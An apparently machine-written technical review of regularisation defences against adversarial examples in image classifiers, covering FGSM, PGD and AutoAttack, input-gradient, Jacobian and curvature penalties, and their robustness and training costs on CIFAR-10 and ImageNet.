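# Regularisation against adversarial examples: the weaknesses it reveals, the robustness it adds and the training time it costs

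## Adversarial examples, regularisation and how training cost is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, shifting a photograph's pixel values by a level or two in the right pattern makes an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had recognised, while a person comparing the two versions sees no difference. This happens to nearly every image. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, attacked a Swin Transformer, a modern image-recognition network, that classified 84.19% of its test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero with changes of at most 1/255 of the pixel range, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

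A defence based on regularisation adds a penalty or constraint to training to favour models whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. The main alternative is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model and trains it to give the right answers on the attacked inputs. Adversarial training works, but it is slow because the attack has to run again at every update of the model. Much of the interest in regularisers comes from the hope that they can provide similar robustness with less computation. Regularisers can also help find weaknesses. Anyone with access to the model can compute the penalised quantity for a given input, and a large value indicates that the model is weak there.

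### The worst case within a budget

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, gives each possible class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model gives the true label y a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability.

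Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example relative to an input x that the classifier gets right, a distance measure and a perturbation budget ε. Another input z is an adversarial example for x if it is a valid input, lies within distance ε of x, and receives a different class. The budget stands in for human perception, which the definition does not mention. Most work on images measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ∞ norm. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to four levels. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change. A model can be robust in one norm and fragile in another, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

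*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such tiny changes do so much damage. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear score has weights that are all 0.01 in size. Moving every number by 4/255 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 4/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 24. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by about 0.06. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the explanation to apply, because their designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train.

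Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the inputs as they come. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the robust version as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation. In the inner maximisation, an attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that most increases the model's loss on a given input, while in the outer minimisation the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the inner maximum is small at some input, no allowed perturbation of that input fools the model, whatever method an attacker uses to search for one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still state the objective in this form in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field.

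Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so adversarial training approximates it. For each batch of training inputs, the developer freezes the weights, runs an attack to find damaging perturbations, and then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for the networks they trained. They defend the procedure on empirical grounds, because the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

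### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value rather than each weight, and takes a single step of full size along its sign:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For a linear model such as logistic regression, the FGSM perturbation is the worst possible one. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, it raised a logistic regression model's error on telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, it is only a first guess at the worst perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than the best result, and notes that taking several smaller steps works better.

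Even single-step adversarial examples, such as those made with FGSM, are far more useful in training than random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a small digit-recognition network that misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on inputs with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel reduced that error only to 86.2%. Training on FGSM examples, regenerated using the current weights at every update, reduced it to 17.9%, though with a somewhat larger network.

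Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the multi-step version. PGD-K takes K smaller steps, each along the sign of the gradient at the current point, and after every step it moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the edge. Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point inside the allowed region. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. They argued that PGD could be trusted because, when they restarted it 100,000 times on the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse perturbations. Their evidence came from a handful of images and did not prove the conjecture, and they said that isolated worse points might exist.

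Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same weights and budget, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Any attack can miss some adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

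This made published figures hard to compare, since each research group chose and tuned its own attack. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take that choice away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail on it:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
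- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs.

The first three are white-box attacks, which use the model's weights and gradients, while Square Attack is black-box. Croce and Hein ran all four attacks on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had claimed for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the published model of Mądry and colleagues, it fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The gap is much wider for some models because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attacker although adversarial examples exist nearby.

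AutoAttack can run up to 1,000 PGD steps, 900 FAB steps and 5,000 black-box queries on a single input, which is too much computation to repeat at every training update. Developers therefore train against an attack that needs much less computation and keep AutoAttack for testing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the Swin Transformer from the opening after adversarial training with PGD-3 and found 77.20% clean accuracy and 56.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The training lowered clean accuracy by seven points and raised robust accuracy by 56.

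### What counts as regularisation

"Regularisation" here has a narrow sense: a penalty added to the training loss, or a constraint on the network, that favours models with a chosen property. With a penalty, training minimises the average of

L(θ, x, y) + λ · R(θ, x, y)

where R measures the unwanted property and λ, the regularisation strength, sets how much it weighs against the ordinary loss. A constraint has no λ of this kind. It rules some networks out altogether.

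Some papers use "regularisation" more broadly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by the network layer at which regularisation acts, and puts adversarial training under the input layer, with noise injection and other ways of altering the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues had already called training on FGSM examples "an effective regularizer", because it also lowered their network's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. This report does not count adversarial training on its own as regularisation, though a developer can add a penalty to it. The broader sense is reasonable, but it rules out asking whether regularisation can replace adversarial training, which is the question most research on penalties tries to answer.

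Logistic regression shows how close the two can come. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be w·x + b. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right, and the loss is ζ(−margin), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The worst perturbation moves every pixel against the sign of its weight and so takes ε‖w‖₁ off the margin, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises

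ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

Weight decay penalises the size of the weights. In its L1 form, it minimises ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁. Adversarial training also includes ‖w‖₁, but inside ζ, where its effect fades once the model classifies an input by a wide margin, whereas weight decay applies the penalty whatever the margin.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do, and more so in deep networks. In their digit-recognition experiments, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An L1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, and the network got stuck at over 5% error on its training data. Weaker penalties allowed the network to train successfully but brought no benefit.

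Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, thought this dismissal premature. They returned to the 3s and 7s and added L2 weight decay, which penalises the squared weights. FGSM error fell from 99% to 59%, while clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. Part of the improvement came from hand-picked starting weights; from a random start, with a much heavier penalty, FGSM error was 64%. They also warn against reading much into any single FGSM error figure, because they reduced it to 25% with an L1 penalty so extreme that they doubted the resulting model.

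Their result is sound, but it is about a linear model, where the weights are the derivative of the score with respect to the input, so penalising the weights also penalises the response to the input. In a deep network, that response depends on the product of many layers of weights and on which units are active for the given input. Two networks with weights of equal total size can therefore react very differently to the same small change. A penalty on the weights does not measure this difference, whereas a penalty on the response measures it directly at the inputs that matter. The response penalty also takes more computation than weight decay, which adds almost nothing to an update because it can be calculated without running the network.

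### Counting the cost in passes

A convenient unit of training compute is the pass, one forward or one backward run through the network. The forward pass computes the scores and the loss, and the backward pass computes gradients. An ordinary update takes one of each, or 2 passes. Each PGD step also takes one of each to get the gradient at the current point, and the update itself follows the last step. PGD-K training therefore takes 2(K + 1) passes per update: 4 for a single FGSM step, 8 for PGD-3, and 16 for the PGD-7 of Mądry and colleagues.

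Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed training batches to check the pass count as a measure of training time. On eight V100 graphics processors, an ordinary batch took 0.749 seconds and a PGD-3 batch took 2.943 seconds, a ratio of 3.9 compared with the 4 expected from the pass count. A batch with a penalty on the input gradient, which they counted as 5 passes, took 1.848 seconds, again almost exactly in proportion to the number of passes.

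The agreement will not always be this good. A backward pass usually takes more arithmetic than a forward one, roughly twice as much when it computes gradients for both the weights and the activations, and less when an attack needs only the input gradient. A penalty that contains a gradient requires second derivatives, so the software must keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass. If these do not fit in memory, the developer has to shrink the batch or recompute some of them. Parallel hardware helps a penalty that needs several independent passes, because they can run at the same time. It helps PGD less, because each step starts where the last one ended, so extra processors can only divide up the images in a batch.

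Counting passes per update also leaves out the number of updates and the size of the network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a network that others had already trained on clean images, which cut a full run from 300 passes through the dataset to 100, and from about three weeks to one. Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification does. Some of their small networks could learn the task from clean images but predicted the same class for every input when trained against PGD. For CIFAR-10 they made the layers ten times wider, which increased the computation in each of the 16 passes per update.

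## Penalties on the input gradient

The most direct penalty is on the size of the input gradient. It follows from the robust objective when the search for the worst perturbation is replaced with a formula that is accurate for small perturbation budgets.

### From the worst perturbation to a penalty

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is close to its first-order approximation:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

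The last term multiplies the change in each pixel value by the matching entry of the input gradient and adds up the results. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose every change separately. The best choice is +ε where the entry is positive and −ε where it is negative, which is the FGSM step. Each pixel value then contributes ε times the absolute size of its entry, so

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

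Without the maximisation, the objective is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, with regularisation strength λ = ε.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, showed that a budget in the ℓp norm gives a penalty in the dual norm ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself, and the penalty is the gradient's ℓ2 norm. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient entry in absolute value, and the penalty is the size of that entry. A developer who expects ℓ∞ attacks should therefore penalise the gradient's ℓ1 norm.

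Many papers penalise the square of the norm instead. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) derives this version by replacing the hard limit on the perturbation's size with a term subtracted from the attacker's gain. Suppose a perturbation of size t raises the loss by t·g, where g is the gradient norm, and the attacker maximises this increase minus t²/(2a), for some constant a. The maximum is a·g²/2, reached at t = a·g. The squared penalty pushes hardest on inputs with the largest gradients, while the plain norm pushes equally hard whatever the gradient's size.

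A logistic model with three inputs shows how good the approximation is. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), it has no bias, and the input (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has a positive label. The score is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−0.45)) = 0.493. The model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.389, so the input gradient is −0.389 times the weights, and its ℓ1 norm is 0.389 × 3.5 = 1.363.

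At a budget of 0.1, the first-order estimate of the worst loss is 0.493 + 0.1 × 1.363 = 0.630. The worst perturbation actually lowers the score by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 to 0.10, where the loss is 0.644. At a budget of 0.3, the estimate is 0.902 and the true value is 1.037. Both estimates are too low because the logistic loss rises more steeply as the score falls. The shortfall is about nine times as large at 0.3 as at 0.1, since the leading error term grows with the square of the budget.

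The same expansion gives a rough distance to the nearest adversarial example. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, estimate it as the rise in loss needed for the model to err, divided by the gradient norm. The logistic model errs once its loss passes log 2 = 0.693, so the estimate is (0.693 − 0.493)/1.363 = 0.147. The true distance is 0.45/3.5 = 0.129.

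### The loss gradient and the Jacobian

A classifier with C classes produces C scores, and each score has its own gradient with respect to the input. These gradients form the rows of a matrix, the Jacobian J, which has one column for every pixel value. Some penalties use the whole Jacobian, usually through its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of all its squared entries. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, showed how this relates to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

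∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian, where the weights are the entries of p − y. When the model puts nearly all the probability on the true class, those weights are close to zero, so the loss gradient is small even if the scores change steeply with the input.

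Multiplying all the weights of the logistic model by ten leaves its predictions unchanged everywhere, and a perturbation of 0.129 is still enough to change the label. But the model becomes much more confident, and the ℓ1 norm of its loss gradient falls from 1.363 to 0.385. At a budget of 0.3, the first-order estimate of the worst loss is 0.126, while the true value is 6.002. The gradient of the score, which a Jacobian penalty measures, grows tenfold.

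For a linear model, the Jacobian penalty is L2 weight decay. Unlike the penalty on the loss gradient, it remains strong on inputs that the model already classifies confidently. Varga and colleagues found that the loss-gradient penalty needed more careful tuning of λ than the alternatives they tried, probably because it vanishes as the model fits its training data. No method was clearly best in their comparison. With 2,000 training images, the loss-gradient penalty gave slightly higher clean accuracy on handwritten digits (97.89% against 97.79%), and the Jacobian penalty gave higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (59.24% against 57.45%). Varga and colleagues did not measure robustness.

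### Double backpropagation

Both penalties contain a derivative with respect to the input, and training needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. Double backpropagation computes it exactly:

1. A forward pass computes the loss.
2. A backward pass computes the input gradient, while the software records every operation of that pass as if it were part of the network.
3. The software takes the norm of the gradient, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the loss.
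4. A further backward run, through everything recorded so far, gives the gradient of the total with respect to the weights.

Drucker and LeCun introduced the method in the early 1990s to make networks more accurate on new data. Varga and colleagues recount that Drucker and LeCun had to derive the gradients by hand and could try the method only on networks with two hidden layers. By the time Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) used it against adversarial examples, standard software could compute the gradients.

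The second derivatives sound worse than they are. A full table of them would need an entry for every pair of a weight and a pixel value, but the method never builds it. For the ℓ1 penalty, with s = sign(∇ₓL), the required gradient is

the rate of change of ∇_θL(θ, x + h·s, y) as h grows from 0

The penalty's gradient with respect to the weights is the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient changes as the input moves in the FGSM direction s. An FGSM update uses the weight gradient at x + ε·s, which equals the clean weight gradient plus ε times this rate, plus terms of order ε². When the budget ε is very small, training with the penalty and FGSM training therefore make almost the same update.

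### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation too slow for large networks and estimated the gradient norm from two values of the loss:

‖∇ₓL‖₂² ≈ [ (L(θ, x + h·d, y) − L(θ, x, y)) / h ]²

The direction d is the input gradient scaled to length one, and h is a small step, 0.01 in the experiments. For the ℓ1 penalty, d is the sign of the gradient, divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. The software computes d first and then treats it as a constant, so the remaining steps need only ordinary backpropagation. Each update takes five passes: a forward and a backward pass to find d, a forward pass at the shifted input, and a backward pass through each of the two losses. In tests, this was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on small digit-recognition networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

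They also saw an advantage in the finite difference's approximation error. Their robustness bound requires a small gradient and a loss that stays close to its first-order approximation across the perturbation budget. An exact gradient penalty acts only on the gradient, but the finite difference also depends on how the loss bends between x and x + h·d, so minimising it discourages bending as well. It can only do so within the step, which has length 0.01, whereas a CIFAR-10 perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on every pixel value has a Euclidean length of about 1.74.

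They trained a ReLU network on CIFAR-10 with the squared ℓ1 penalty and compared it with PGD-7 training. The accuracies below are percentages of 1,000 test images, and the training times are for one consumer graphics card.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 | 5.22 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.15 |
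| PGD-7, budget 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.82 |
| PGD-7, budget 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.10 |

The penalty multiplied training time by 2.5, which matches the ratio of 5 passes to 2. PGD-7 multiplied it by between 5 and 6, less than the factor of 8 expected from the pass count. Finlay and Oberman put the robustness gap at about 5%, but in their own figures it varies a lot with the perturbation budget. The better of the two penalised models trails the best adversarially trained one by 1.7 points at 2/255 and by 12.7 points at 8/255. PGD-7 training at the smaller budget also beats that penalised model in all three accuracy columns, for about twice the training time. The penalty therefore gave much, but not all, of the robustness of adversarial training in less time.

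For each image, they ran four attacks and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. One attack used no gradients, which makes serious gradient masking less likely. The tests predate AutoAttack, though, so the true robust accuracies could be lower.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used the squared ℓ2 penalty to train a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Training took 33.87 hours on four consumer graphics cards, 67% more than the 20.30 hours it took without the penalty and somewhat above the 50% increase given in their summary. The penalty raised top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores, from about 10% to 47% against perturbations of 2/255. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 4%. They were unable to train an adversarial baseline on ImageNet, so these results don't show how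 the penalty compares with adversarial training.

### Random projections

The full Jacobian has a cost problem of its own. A backward pass gives the input gradient of a single number, so the exact Jacobian needs one backward pass per class, which means 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoided this by combining the scores at random. They draw a random vector v of length one with an entry for each class, multiply each score by its entry and add up the results. One backward pass from that sum gives Jᵀv, and on average over v,

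C · ‖Jᵀv‖₂² = ‖J‖_F²

Two classes are enough to see why. Let the rows of the Jacobian be a and b, and let v = (cos φ, sin φ) for a random angle φ. Then

‖Jᵀv‖₂² = cos²φ ‖a‖₂² + sin²φ ‖b‖₂² + 2 sin φ cos φ (a · b)

Over all angles, cos²φ and sin²φ both average one half, and the last term averages zero. Doubling the average therefore gives ‖a‖₂² + ‖b‖₂², the squared Frobenius norm. Varga and colleagues had published the same trick two years earlier, but used it only to improve clean accuracy.

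A single random vector gives a noisy estimate for one image. Hoffman and colleagues bounded its relative variance by 2(C − 1)/(C + 2), which for ten classes means a typical error of up to 122%. Averaging over a batch of 100 similar images reduces this to about 12%. On a small digit-recognition network, training with one random vector gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty, and took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. The largest slowdown they saw was a factor of about 2, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

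The penalty cut the Frobenius norm of the digit network's Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. The evidence on robustness is weaker. The penalised digit network held up better under PGD than one trained on FGSM examples, but that baseline drew its training budgets at random between 0 and 0.01, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 32/255. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to adversarial training gave mixed results under PGD. The ImageNet results also showed gains under attack, but they were preliminary and came from single runs. The experiments make a good case that penalising the full Jacobian takes little compute, but they leave open how much robustness the penalty adds under a modern attack.

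### The penalty on ImageNet in 2024

The early results left gradient penalties with a poor reputation on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues went back to the simplest version, the ℓ1 norm computed by double backpropagation, and tried it on a modern transformer. They minimised

0.8 · L(θ, x, y) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The software divides pixel values by a standard deviation σ, here 0.225, before they enter the network, so ε/σ is the budget in the network's own units. The first-order derivation would weight the two terms equally, and they made the penalty 1.5 times as heavy as that.

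The network was again the pretrained Swin Transformer, in its base size (Swin-B). They took most of the settings from the strongest published recipe for adversarial training on ImageNet, including its data augmentation and weight averaging, and trained a PGD-3 model from the same starting weights for comparison. The penalised model never trained on an adversarial example. AutoAttack gave these results:

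| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Passes | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.749 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 5 | 1.848 |
| PGD-3 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 8 | 2.943 |

At 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD-3 training in 63% of the time, with slightly higher clean accuracy. A heavier penalty, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, and 30 more passes through the dataset narrowed the gap a little. Robust accuracy rose to 52.48%, while clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%.

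FGSM training would take even less computation, at 4 passes, and to first order it minimises the same thing. In their test, however, it collapsed after epoch 43 (an epoch is one run through the dataset). Just before the collapse, the FGSM-trained model was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised model. By epoch 57, the FGSM-trained model classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but fewer than 10% under PGD-100. Training with the penalty did not collapse at any point in the full 100 epochs, so the extra pass seems worthwhile.

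A model trained to have small gradients may owe its apparent robustness to gradient masking, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for it. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks raised it by 0.08. The penalised model correctly classified 63.59% of adversarial examples made on the PGD-3 model, but only 54% of those made by attacking it directly with PGD-100. If its gradients had been misleading, the transferred examples should have fooled it more often than the direct attack did. Together with AutoAttack's black-box component, these checks make it likely that most of the measured robustness is real.

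Their CIFAR-10 result is limited evidence of how the penalty compares with adversarial training at its best, because the baseline was weak. At 8/255, the penalty gave 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, against 69.81% and 42.05% for PGD-3 training. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had beaten that baseline on both measures years before. Its network was much wider, though, so comparing the two models is not a fair test of the training methods. The ImageNet comparison deserves more weight because its baseline used a leading recipe, although it comes from one research group and covers a single transformer.

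### Why ReLU networks fail

Most of the older experiments used networks built with ReLU, an activation function that returns its input when positive and 0 otherwise. Swin transformers use GELU, which has nearly the same shape but no sharp corner. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that the corner explained the earlier failures and tested this on a ResNet-50. They replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or with SiLUs, another smooth function, and briefly retrained each network to recover from the change. They gave the ReLU original the same retraining. Each version then went through 50 epochs of training with either the penalty or PGD-3, with these results at 4/255:

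| Training | Activation | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| PGD-3 | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| PGD-3 | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| PGD-3 | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty and only one point with PGD-3.

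The problem can be seen in a single unit with output ReLU(w·x + b), where w = 2, x = 1 and b = −1.99. The input to the ReLU is 0.01, so the unit is on and its slope with respect to x is 2. Lowering b by 0.02 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to 0. But the slope stays at 2 until the unit switches off, so its derivative with respect to b is zero. Gradient descent on the slope can therefore only shrink w, even though a tiny change in b would remove the slope entirely. With GELU or SiLU, the slope falls gradually as b falls, so gradient descent also lowers b.

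In a deep ReLU network, the input gradient depends on which of the many units are on. An update that would shrink the gradient if the same units stayed on can switch some of them on or off, and the penalty then jumps to a value that can't be predicted from its derivative. Varga and colleagues had already pointed out that the Jacobian penalty in such networks is a discontinuous function of the weights and provides no gradient for the biases. Adversarial training avoids most of these problems because it needs only first derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and the loss itself has no jumps.

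The penalised ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.94% fits this account, because it shows that the network had failed to learn the task. If training had instead hidden its weaknesses, the network should still have classified ordinary photographs well.

Still, the penalty can work on ReLU networks. Varga and colleagues saw no optimisation problems that they could trace to the jumps in ReLU's derivative, and guessed that a single update rarely switches enough units to matter. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 network also used ReLUs, and the penalty raised its accuracy at 8/255 from 1% to 41%. Their finite differences may have helped, because when a step crosses a corner, the estimate depends on where the corner lies. The ResNet-50 experiment used a much harder dataset and only one penalty strength, high enough to rival adversarial training. With a weaker penalty, a ReLU network might have trained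 properly and gained some robustness, though probably not as much.

The optimiser and learning rate mattered as well as the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks failed under a strong penalty if they were trained without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, or if the learning rate was too high in the first epochs. The gradient norm, and therefore the penalty, changes enormously at the start of training. This may have caused some of the older failures.

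### Why the gap grows with the budget

On Swin-B, the penalised model trailed the PGD-3 model by 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. The gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may understate the penalty's disadvantage, because the PGD-3 model was trained for a budget of 4/255 and one trained for a smaller budget might have done better there. Under PGD-100, the gap kept growing at larger budgets but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255.

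One would expect this pattern from the logistic example. The penalty controls the first-order term, and the error of the first-order estimate grows roughly with the square of the budget. PGD training uses the actual loss at perturbed inputs, so it also lowers the part of the loss that the estimate misses.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found direct evidence for this explanation. At clean test images, the two models had the same average gradient size, 0.31 in the ℓ2 norm. Along the straight line from each clean image to an attacked version of it, the gradient grew for both models, but faster for the penalised one. The penalty had flattened the loss at the clean images, but the slope increased again a short distance away.

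One remedy is to apply the penalty at points near the image. Training for ten more epochs with the penalty at images with random noise improved AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.4 points. Training the adversarially trained model for one epoch with the penalty at PGD-3 examples gave 56.49%, slightly above the 56.12% of adversarial training alone. But finding those examples requires running the attack at every update, which is the computation the penalty was supposed to avoid.

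## Penalties on curvature, and the collapse of single-step training

On Swin-B, the gradient penalty flattened the loss at the images, but the loss steepened again a short distance away. Curvature penalties are designed to reduce this steepening. The steepening can also undermine FGSM training, which uses the gradient at one point to find the worst perturbation within the budget. When the gradient no longer indicates that perturbation reliably, an FGSM-trained model can lose nearly all its robustness within one epoch.

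### Curvature and local linearity

Write L(x) for the loss at x, with the weights and label fixed. With the next term added, the first-order approximation becomes

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x) + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of pixel values. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss, the rates at which the slope changes along a set of perpendicular directions. For a CIFAR-10 image there are 3,072 of them, far too many to compute at every training update. The product of H with a single direction z needs only two gradients:

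Hz ≈ [∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)] / h

In a ReLU network, the step h must be long enough to cross some of the corners, because the scores bend nowhere else.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the error over the whole budget instead:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |

γ is the largest gap between the loss and its linear estimate over all the perturbations the attacker is allowed. If γ is close to zero, the loss is locally linear. For the overconfident logistic model whose loss gradient had almost vanished, γ is at least 5.9 at a budget of 0.3, so it reveals a weakness that the gradient does not.

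Curvature alone can also make a small gradient misleading. Suppose two models each have a loss of 0.2 at an input with one pixel value, and each misclassifies the input once its loss passes 0.693. Model A has a slope of 1 and no curvature, so its nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.493. Model B has a slope of only 0.1 but a curvature of 10, so its loss at distance t is 0.2 + 0.1t + 5t². The first-order estimate puts B's nearest adversarial example at 4.93, ten times as far away as A's, but it is at 0.304. A gradient penalty would therefore favour B, although B is more fragile. At a budget of 0.4, γ is 0 for A and 0.8 for B.

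Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, prove a general version for two classes, assuming that the quadratic approximation holds. Let c be the rise in loss needed for an error, g the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. The smallest perturbation that fools the model, in Euclidean length, is at least

(‖g‖₂/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1 )

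An upper bound has the same form, with ‖g‖₂ replaced by the gradient's component along the direction of greatest curvature. Both bounds shrink as ν grows, and they coincide when the gradient points exactly along that direction. On CIFAR-10 it comes fairly close. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 expected for random directions.

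The same fine-tuning also sharply reduced the curvature, which shows in ordinary attack results. At a budget of 4/255, the original ResNet-18 classified 38.0% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The two are close because PGD's 20 small steps gain little over FGSM's one large step when the loss is nearly linear.

### Penalising the change in the gradient

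Adversarial training might produce low curvature as a side effect of something else that causes the robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by penalising curvature without training on any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds

λ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

where z is the FGSM direction, scaled to length one. Penalising every direction equally would require many values of z. But a few eigenvalues account for most of the curvature, and the gradient points roughly towards the largest, so they made do with one direction. Curvature averaged over random directions fell too during training, although the penalty never measured it.

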